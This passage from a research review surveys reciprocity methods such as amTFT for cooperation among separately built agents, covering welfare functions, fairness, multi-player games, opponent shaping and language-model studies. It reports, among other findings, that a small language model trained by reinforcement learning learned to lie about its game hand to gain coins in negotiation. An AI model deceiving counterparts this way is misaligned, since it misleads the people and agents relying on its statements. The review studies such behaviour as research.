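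2. If the partner is defecting, the agent punishes it as in ordinary amTFT.

A designer could implement the first check by keeping a separate balance for each function in W and looking for one whose debits stay close to 0. In the concert game, a partner that always chooses Stravinsky has debits of −1 under the sum but 0 under the inequity-averse function. The designer should judge a whole stretch of play against a single function, because otherwise each selfish action could be excused by whichever function allowed it.

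If both agents accept the same two functions and draw new ones at random, they match with probability 1/2 on each attempt and need two attempts on average. With ten functions they would need ten attempts, and each attempt uses up turns. Stastny and colleagues suggest giving more weight to functions that the partner is likely to use. The designer also has to train a cooperative policy for every function in W.

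In the concert game, the two agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no function in common. In the asymmetric Coin Game, the worst pairing improved from 0.12 to 0.91 when the first player accepted either standard, and to 0.69 when the second did.

Flexibility did not help every pairing. When both players followed the sum, they scored 0.82, but the score fell to 0.69 when the second player accepted either standard. The flexible agent may have lost time by starting with the wrong function or by switching away from the right one. The paper gives no standard errors for these scores, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

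A finite set also fits poorly with a continuum of standards, because two designers who choose slightly different values of ρ have no function in common even though they want almost the same outcome. An agent would need to accept standards close enough to its own, and its designer would have to decide how close is enough.

### The cost of being flexible

An agent that accepts several standards ends up with whichever one an inflexible partner insists on. The working draft shows this with a simple protocol for the concert game. Before play, both agents announce which welfare functions they accept. If the sets overlap, they pick a shared function at random, and otherwise each follows its own favourite. If we leave out agents that accept only the standard they like less, the payoffs are:

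| | Player 2 accepts either | Player 2 insists on equality |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts either** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 insists on the sum** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If both are flexible, player 1 could gain 1 by insisting on the sum, and player 2 could gain 0.5 by insisting on equality, so mutual flexibility is not an equilibrium. If both insist, they get nothing. In one equilibrium, each designer builds a flexible agent with probability 2/3. Both agents then insist in one game out of nine, and the average payoffs fall to 2.67 and 1.33.

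A player that can visibly commit itself has an advantage. Stastny and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a house buyer whose board has authorised him to pay at most $16,000. If the seller knows this and has made no commitment, the buyer gets the house at that price. But if the seller has also committed to accepting no less than $19,000, there is no sale.

The appendix to the 2021 paper shows that any method faces this trade-off. If each welfare function has an equilibrium that maximises it, and each player follows the function that favours it, neither player can get more than it would by accepting the other's standard. In the concert game, player 1 can then get at most 2 and player 2 at most 1. If player 1 could get more than 2 by insisting on Bach against an inequity-averse partner, it would have a reason to abandon the Stravinsky outcome, so that outcome would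 not be an equilibrium.

Payoffs of 2 and 1 are still much better than 0 and 0. *Cooperative Oracles* formalises a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for cooperating with agents that have different ideas of fairness. An agent may accept less than it considers fair, as long as its partner does no better than it would have under the agent's own standard. In the concert game, the players could meet at Bach a third of the time, at Stravinsky a third of the time, and deliberately miss each other the rest of the time. This gives them exactly 2 and 1. Player 1 then gains nothing by insisting on Bach, and would lose by insisting if the players missed each other slightly more often. Neither version of amTFT can make this partial concession.

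The best compromise may involve accepting some exploitation. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) studies a related trade-off, in which a designer accepts that a player could gain a little by deviating alone. In one experiment, allowing a gain of 0.1 instead of 0 raised total welfare from 0.4 to 1.0. But a single algorithm computed the solution for all the players, so the result doesn't show how much an agent should concede to a stranger.

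Separately built agents may also do better if they can talk. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of different language models often negotiated better than two copies of the same model when their goals conflicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini together reached 79.8% joint efficiency, compared with 63.7% and 68.2% when each was paired with a copy of itself. The advantage shrank as the goals became more compatible. However, these models had no fixed welfare functions, so they were freer to compromise than two amTFT(w) agents would be.

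### Fairness between unequal players

Recent work on asymmetric dilemmas looks for a better definition of fairness. Demir and colleagues start from the problem that equal rewards can be a poor sign of cooperation when players have different opportunities. In their example, two prisoners face a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the second has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence:

| Outcome | Payoffs (years in prison, as negatives) | Difference | Payoffs rescaled to each prisoner's range |
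|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −6 | 5 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Only the first defects | 0, −8 | 8 | 1, 0 |
| Only the second defects | −3, −5 | 2 | 0, 1 |
| Both defect | −2, −7 | 5 | 0.33, 0.33 |

The prison terms are most equal when the second prisoner betrays the first, so an agent that tries to equalise raw rewards has a reason to defect.

Demir and colleagues found this in experiments with Harvest, a game in which ten agents collect apples that grow back only if the agents leave some nearby. The agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 turns. Half of the agents received a reward of 0.5 per apple and the other half received 1.5. One standard fairness method penalised the low-reward agents so heavily for falling behind that they stopped moving. Under another, the low-reward agents aimed their beams at the high-reward agents, which narrowed the gap.

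The proposed solution measures each agent's recent reward against its own range:

rescaled reward = (reward − lowest so far) / (highest so far − lowest so far)

It also weights fairness more heavily for agents with more influence on others, and lets agents estimate one another's rescaled rewards from local communication. With these changes, agents in asymmetric versions of Coins learned to cooperate faster, and the low-reward agents in Harvest no longer singled out the high-reward ones.

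Rescaling eases the problem for agents that train together under one rule, but it only partly resolves disagreement between designers. In the concert game, it turns (4, 1) and (2, 2) into (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). This makes the game symmetric, so designers who both rescale would agree on the fair coin. A designer who adds up raw rewards would still want Bach every time. The designers would then disagree about whether to compare the players' rewards in their original units, rather than about which welfare function to use.

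The method also requires a choice of fairness weights, which Demir and colleagues set by hand. In one version of Coins, they gave the high-reward agent a weight of 12 and the low-reward agent a weight of 4. Another designer might choose different weights, or measure different reward ranges in training. The experiments did not pair agents trained under different rules, so they do not show how much such differences matter.

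Designers who agree on the ranges may still disagree about the outcome. Suppose two players divide a pie and get nothing if they fail to agree. The first player's utility equals its share, while the second is risk-averse and its utility is the square root of its share. Both utilities already run from 0 to 1, so rescaling changes nothing. Maximizing the sum of the utilities gives the first player 75% of the pie, maximizing their product gives it 67%, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it 62%.

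## Larger environments and more than two players

Even when two designers agree completely on what cooperation is, they can use amTFT only if the environment meets certain requirements. Coins meets all of them, but many larger games don't.

Two such games are Harvest, described earlier, and Cleanup. In Cleanup, agents earn 1 for each apple they collect, but apples grow only if the nearby river is clean. Waste keeps building up. Removing it earns nothing and requires leaving the orchard, so each agent does best if the others clean. The game starts with slightly too much waste for any apples to grow. Eccles and colleagues used five-player, 1,000-turn versions of both games, in which each agent sees only part of the map.

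### What the environment has to provide

| Requirement | Does Cleanup meet it? | How failure shows | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate simulator during play | Yes, if the agent can copy the game, but rollouts must run until the waste affects the apples | Cooperative strangers build up debits wherever the simulator is wrong | A learned Q function |
| The partner's reward function | Yes, because an apple is worth 1 to everyone | The agent misses profitable defection, or punishes actions that gain the partner nothing | Monitoring the agent's own rewards |
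| Visible actions | Only while the partner is in view | The agent's rewards fall but the balance doesn't rise | CCC |
| Two well-defined policies | No, because the players can divide the cleaning in many ways | Separately trained cooperators all clean, or all collect apples | A range of policies, or matching the partner's degree of cooperation |
| A punishment aimed at one partner | Not through selfish play, but agents can fine one another | Other cooperators lose reward and start punishing too | A fine or temporary exclusion |
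| Enough remaining play to punish | Yes, except near the end | The partner defects late in the game | A random ending |

In the earlier Coins example with T = 6, the punishment has to last about 170 turns. If both players know that the game lasts 500 turns, a punishment that starts after turn 330 will be too short.

A random ending removes this safe period, but the game must still be likely to continue. Tit-for-tat, for instance, needs a continuation probability of at least 2/3 at the usual payoffs. In an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, the probability is only 0.6, and tit-for-tat's partner earns 7.81 by alternating between defection and cooperation but 7.5 by always cooperating.

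### Partners that misreport their rewards

Outside a test game, often only the partner's designer knows the partner's rewards, and that designer has reasons to lie. Understating the value of stolen coins makes each debit smaller, as in an earlier example. Greatly overstating that value can bring an even larger gain, because it changes the cooperative policy.

Suppose the partner's designer reports that a red coin, which belongs to the agent, is worth v to the partner. The reported total changes by v − 2 when the partner takes a red coin, since the agent loses 2, and rises by 1 when the agent takes it. If v is above 3, a policy that maximises the reported total leaves every red coin to the partner, which can then take them all without adding to its balance. A smaller exaggeration, such as v = 2, backfires because the cooperative policy still rules out theft, and each theft adds about twice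 as much to the balance as it would under an honest report.

Players can still have an incentive to misreport their payoffs under a different welfare function. If the players in the earlier concert game maximise the product of their payoffs, neither can gain by multiplying all its reported payoffs by the same number. But player 2 can gain by claiming that Bach is worth 0.5 to it instead of 1. The players then choose Bach a sixth of the time instead of half, which raises player 2's true average payoff from 1.5 to 1.83 and lowers player 1's from 3 to 2.33.

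Agents can learn to misreport without anyone teaching them to. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025), language models divided coins after exchanging messages. Each player held a rock, paper or scissors hand, and coins were worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small model against a fixed larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. The small model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, so that it appeared to value the coins more, and the larger model accepted. Models trained selfishly against copies of themselves reported their hands honestly and then asked for all the coins.

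An amTFT designer could compare a partner's reported rewards with its behaviour. If a partner reports that red coins are worth almost nothing to it but crosses the board to collect them, the report is probably false. When this check isn't possible, monitoring the agent's own rewards is safer.

### Four objections to amTFT

Eccles and colleagues make four objections to earlier schemes that switch between two policies, including amTFT:

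- reciprocity can match many degrees of cooperation, not just full cooperation and full defection;
- it applies to groups as well as pairs;
- it does not require an agent to observe other players' rewards;
- an agent can learn it online, during play, instead of planning with a simulator.

CCC already addresses the objection about rewards. The objection about degrees is partly right. An amTFT agent punishes a larger balance for longer, but if its partner does half its share, the agent can't respond by doing half of its own. Learning online removes the need for a simulator, but it takes many games, whereas amTFT is designed for a single game with a stranger. The objection about groups is the hardest to answer, because both amTFT's cooperative policy and its punishment can fail with more than two players.

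### Matching a partner's niceness

Eccles and colleagues' alternative trains two kinds of agent together. An "innovator" learns from its own reward alone. An "imitator" also receives an extra reward for behaving as well towards the innovator as the innovator has behaved towards it:

extra reward = −(N_imitator − N_innovator)²

The niceness network described earlier estimates how nice each action is, and N is a discounted sum of these estimates over an agent's recent actions. If the innovator's N is 6 and the imitator's is 2, the imitator's extra reward is −16. If the imitator raises its N to 5, the extra reward is −1. The imitator also loses reward by being nicer than the innovator, so it has a reason to stop helping when the innovator does.

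For comparison, the researchers also trained imitators with hand-written measures of niceness. These measures counted thefts in Coins and the waste an agent removed in Cleanup. In Harvest, the measure scored each apple an agent took by the number of other apples nearby, up to three, because apples grow back faster near others.

In Coins, imitators with the hand-written measure did better than selfish agents but, like those using the niceness network, did worse than amTFT. The researchers conclude that training two policies in advance and simulating them is worthwhile when a designer can do it. They suggest that imitators might do better if they matched the highest or lowest of the innovator's recent niceness scores, which would make their responses more clear-cut.

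For Harvest, the researchers measured sustainability as the average fraction of the game that had passed when an agent collected an apple. Collecting evenly over the game gives 0.5. Selfish agents scored 0.1, so their average collection time was turn 100 of 1,000. With one innovator and four imitators, sustainability and group reward also fell early in training but recovered. The recovery was faster and group reward was higher with the hand-written measure.

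In Cleanup, groups with imitators removed much more waste and earned much more than selfish groups. The innovator set out to clean the river from time to time, and several imitators joined it. Imitators using the niceness network did almost as well as those using the hand-written measure. *The Imitation Game* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), a short version of the work, reports that both innovators and imitators did better than agents in selfish groups in all three games.

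To check that the imitators were responding to the innovator in Cleanup, the researchers trained another network to predict every agent's actions and measured how strongly its predictions linked one agent to another. The link from innovator to imitator was 0.97 with the hand-written measure and 0.35 with the niceness network, compared with 0.27 between selfish agents. The niceness network's figure is only modestly above that baseline, so it is weak evidence of reciprocity. Imitators that copied the innovator's actions but not its niceness did no better than selfish agents, which is a stronger result.

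Higher group rewards alone don't prove reciprocity. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes earlier work in which selfish learners in Harvest first exhaust the apples and then learn to remove their rivals with the beam. With fewer agents collecting, the apples have time to grow back, even though no agent holds back voluntarily.

The experiments also avoid much of the difficulty of larger groups. All four imitators respond to the same innovator, so none of them has to reward one player while punishing another. The imitators train with that innovator, so the results don't show how they would treat a player they hadn't trained with.

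### Punishing one player among many

In a two-player game, selfish play affects only the partner. In a larger group, it also hurts players who have cooperated. Suppose five players decide each turn whether to clean a river. Cleaning costs the cleaner 3 and gives every player 1, including the cleaner:

| Number who clean | Each cleaner earns | Each other player earns |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | – |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
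| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

If one player defects, it earns 4 instead of 2. If a single agent punishes it by not cleaning, the defector still earns 3, which is more than it would earn by cooperating. Three of the other four players have to stop cleaning before the defector earns less than it would by cooperating.

The first agent to punish also looks like a defector, because by not cleaning it gains 2 compared with what the cooperative policy would give it, as the original defector did. The other amTFT agents would add this gain to its balance and might punish it too. L-TFT agents avoid such retaliation by announcing their punishments, but an announcement doesn't reduce the losses from punishing. If all four cooperators punish for one turn, every player loses 2. The cooperators bear 8 of the 10 points lost, although they lost only 4 from the original defection.

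Training the cooperative policy on the total reward causes a further problem in Cleanup. The total may be highest when one agent cleans for the whole game while the others collect apples. The cleaning agent then earns nothing, and it would also earn about nothing if everyone defected, since no apples would grow. The threat of mutual defection therefore cannot deter it from leaving the river.

A punishment that affects only one player avoids much of this. In the versions that Wei and colleagues describe, an agent can spend 1 to make another lose 50. An amTFT agent could keep a separate balance for each partner and fine whichever one passed the threshold, though nobody appears to have tested this. Each player would still prefer someone else to spend the 1. A mistaken fine would also take away what a cooperator earns from 50 apples.

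*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) describes the recent method most similar to amTFT. When another player defects, the agent punishes it with a probability specific to that player, and punishes more severe defection more heavily. If a player keeps defecting despite being punished, the agent punishes it less often to avoid wasting effort. A tolerance threshold prevents the agent from treating a low rate of defection as a sign that punishment has failed. But the threshold only affects how often the agent punishes, and doesn't switch it between a cooperative and a defecting policy. The method could also reward persistent defection, since a defector that ignores the first punishments will face fewer later.

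### When help runs in a circle

In some groups, a player can't directly punish the player that has harmed it. Suppose A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A. A player that helps loses 1, and the player it helps gains 2, so if everyone helps, each earns 1 per turn.

Ordinary tit-for-tat fails here even if everyone is willing to cooperate. A receives nothing from B, because B can only help C, so A stops helping B. The players could instead help whenever they received help from anyone on the previous turn. If C then stops helping, the results are:

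| Turn | Who helps | A earns | B earns | C earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | B | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The punishment reaches C only after passing through B, which did nothing wrong. By then C has earned 4 instead of 2, so the breakdown in cooperation has to last three turns before C is worse off. In a circle of n players, a defector gains extra for n − 1 turns before the punishment arrives. To restore cooperation, C has to help A for two turns before it receives any help.

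Le Gléau and colleagues designed graph-based tit-for-tat for such cases. Before the game, the agent trains a policy for each set of players it might help, using the sum of their rewards and its own. During play, it proceeds as follows:

1. It estimates who could help whom, and records this as a network of possible cooperation.
2. It estimates how much each player is currently helping each of the others.
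3. It uses tit-for-tat to adjust how much help it offers in total and to each player, based on what they have given and received.
4. It looks for the cycle that can carry the most help from itself through other players and back again, and picks the policy that helps the next player in that cycle.

The researchers tested this in their game with four rooms, arranged so that every coin in an agent's room belonged to the next agent in the circle. The scores are per turn, multiplied by 100:

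| Strategy | Total reward | Safety | Incentive to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 2.1 | −1.0 | −15.5 |
| Ordinary tit-for-tat | 5.8 | −1.2 | −18.0 |
| Graph-based tit-for-tat | 65.3 | −0.4 | 18.8 |
| Unconditional cooperation | 67.8 | −15.2 | −17.8 |

Graph-based tit-for-tat achieved almost as much as unconditional cooperation and was much harder to exploit. But the agent needs to know who is cooperating. When the researchers gave it this information in a separate test, it scored 14.5 for the incentive to cooperate and 0.3 for safety. When it had to detect cooperation itself, these scores fell to −16.0 and −14.1, close to those for unconditional cooperation. The same failure occurred with the two pairs of agents described earlier, so the circle did not cause it.

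The number of policies each agent needs also grows quickly with the number of players. An agent needs one policy for every set of other players it might help, which means eight policies in a four-player game and 512 in a ten-player game.

### Opponent shaping

The main rival approach is opponent shaping, in which an agent tries to steer what its partner learns. This can lead to cooperation, but an agent can also use it to exploit its partner. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a language model averaged 2.98 points in one repeated game by steering a learning opponent, which averaged 1.01.

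Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduce shaping to a small change in ordinary reinforcement learning. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average in the same situation. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's own advantage at turn t with

own advantage + β × δ × (discounted sum of own past advantages) × (partner's advantage)

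where β sets the strength of the effect. If the game has gone well for the agent so far, it learns to favour actions that help the partner. If it has gone badly, the sum is negative and the agent learns to favour actions that hurt the partner. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the result resembles tit-for-tat. In Coins, the agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with unconditional cooperators, and a constant defector couldn't exploit them.

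Duque and colleagues also tested the method in a seven-player game similar to Harvest, with five copies of the trained agent and two exploiters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a selfish baseline scores 1, their agents averaged 1.63, while the best alternative averaged 0.94. This is the best result here for a reciprocal method in a large environment, but the researchers selected the best of ten training runs.

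Later work gives some reason for caution. Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce several shaping methods before running a tournament in November 2026, and excluded Advantage Alignment because it failed their checks. SHAPER, which learns to shape opponents over many games, won in Coins. But it scored lowest of the five entrants when it played a copy of itself, so its win doesn't show that it cooperates well. Lee and colleagues' own method, which discovers its learning rule automatically, came third. The rule it found for Coins was almost the same as ordinary reinforcement learning, so it wasn't shaping its opponents. The tournament didn't include amTFT, and the researchers left Harvest and Cleanup for future work.

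Shaping may also have trouble singling out a defector. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the Advantage Alignment formula for more than two players. It multiplies the agent's past advantages by the current advantage of every other player and adds up the results. If one player harms the agent, the formula makes the agent less helpful to all of them. The formula doesn't direct the agent to tell the players apart, though a network with memory might still learn to.

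Agents may not need special mechanisms to learn this kind of cooperation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained neural network agents with memory to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents played half their games against other learners and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. They had to work out during each game what kind of partner they faced, and they learned to cooperate. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies or told the agents whom they were facing, the agents learned to defect. The varied partners made agents adapt within a game, which let other learners pressure them into cooperating. The study tested only this small game, so it doesn't show that the method works in larger environments.

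### Language-model agents

Language models often cooperate without special training, but the evidence that they reciprocate is mixed. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), models played a game in which players contribute tokens to a common fund. When people play it, the option to punish others raises last-round contributions by about 12 tokens. Among the models, the option lowered those contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Punishment in one round was barely correlated with punishment in the next (between −0.13 and 0.12), so there was little sign of retaliation.

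*The Memory Curse* (2026) tested seven models in four repeated dilemmas and reports that a longer record of past play made them less inclined to cooperate. According to Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, looking ahead matters more than a longer memory. An agent that only predicts its partner's next move and makes the best immediate reply will generally defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. To sustain cooperation, it has to infer the partner's whole strategy and consider how its own action will affect later rounds. Kang proves that agents that do this eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, but this alone doesn't guarantee cooperation, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

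Piche and colleagues provide the clearest example of conditional cooperation. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning made language models greedy, and used Advantage Alignment to train a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to reciprocate. In one game, two players repeatedly divided hats, books and balls that they valued differently. Trained agents averaged 109.8 when playing each other, while constant defectors averaged 82.5. Against a trained agent, an unconditional cooperator earned 102.7 and a defector earned 86.5. The agent earned 82.0 against the defector. By the measures used for amTFT, the agents' Safety was −0.5 (82.0 − 82.5) and their IncentC was 16.2 (102.7 − 86.5).

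In the coin-dividing game, the researchers also trained a new selfish learner against a fixed copy of the agent, and the learner came to cooperate. However, two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents. The agents also partly exploited unconditional cooperators, earning 134 while the cooperators earned 102.7. All the games had only two players.

Groups of language models can also cooperate for reasons other than reciprocity. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) had agents share a resource that grows back. Electing a leader to propose a harvesting policy raised welfare by 55.4% and made the resource last 128.6% longer. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), language models wrote policies for ten players in Cleanup. This approach could give amTFT a cooperative policy for a large game, but it gives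 a self-interested partner no reason to follow that policy.

Group results can also hide how individuals behave. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) placed models in the networks used in an earlier experiment with people, and found that similar overall cooperation did not mean that individual agents behaved like people. Other tests look at individual responses more directly. *SODE* (2026) compares how often a model cooperates with generous and exploitative partners, and *CoopEval* (2026) records what a model does after each action by its partner. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) classifies play as unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection, tit-for-tat or Pavlov. These categories can't identify an agent that tolerates small gains until their total reaches a threshold.

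None of these language-model studies appears to give an agent a running balance and a threshold that switches it between a cooperative and a defecting policy, so their agents may reciprocate but are not versions of amTFT. A designer could build one by giving a model two sets of instructions, or training two versions of it, and using ordinary code to keep the balance and switch between them. The code would still need a reliable estimate of what the partner gained. *OpenSocialJax* (2026), in which five language models play games similar to Cleanup and Harvest, could be a place to test such an agent. Its agents can keep notes on what others have done, but each model chooses what to record and how to respond.
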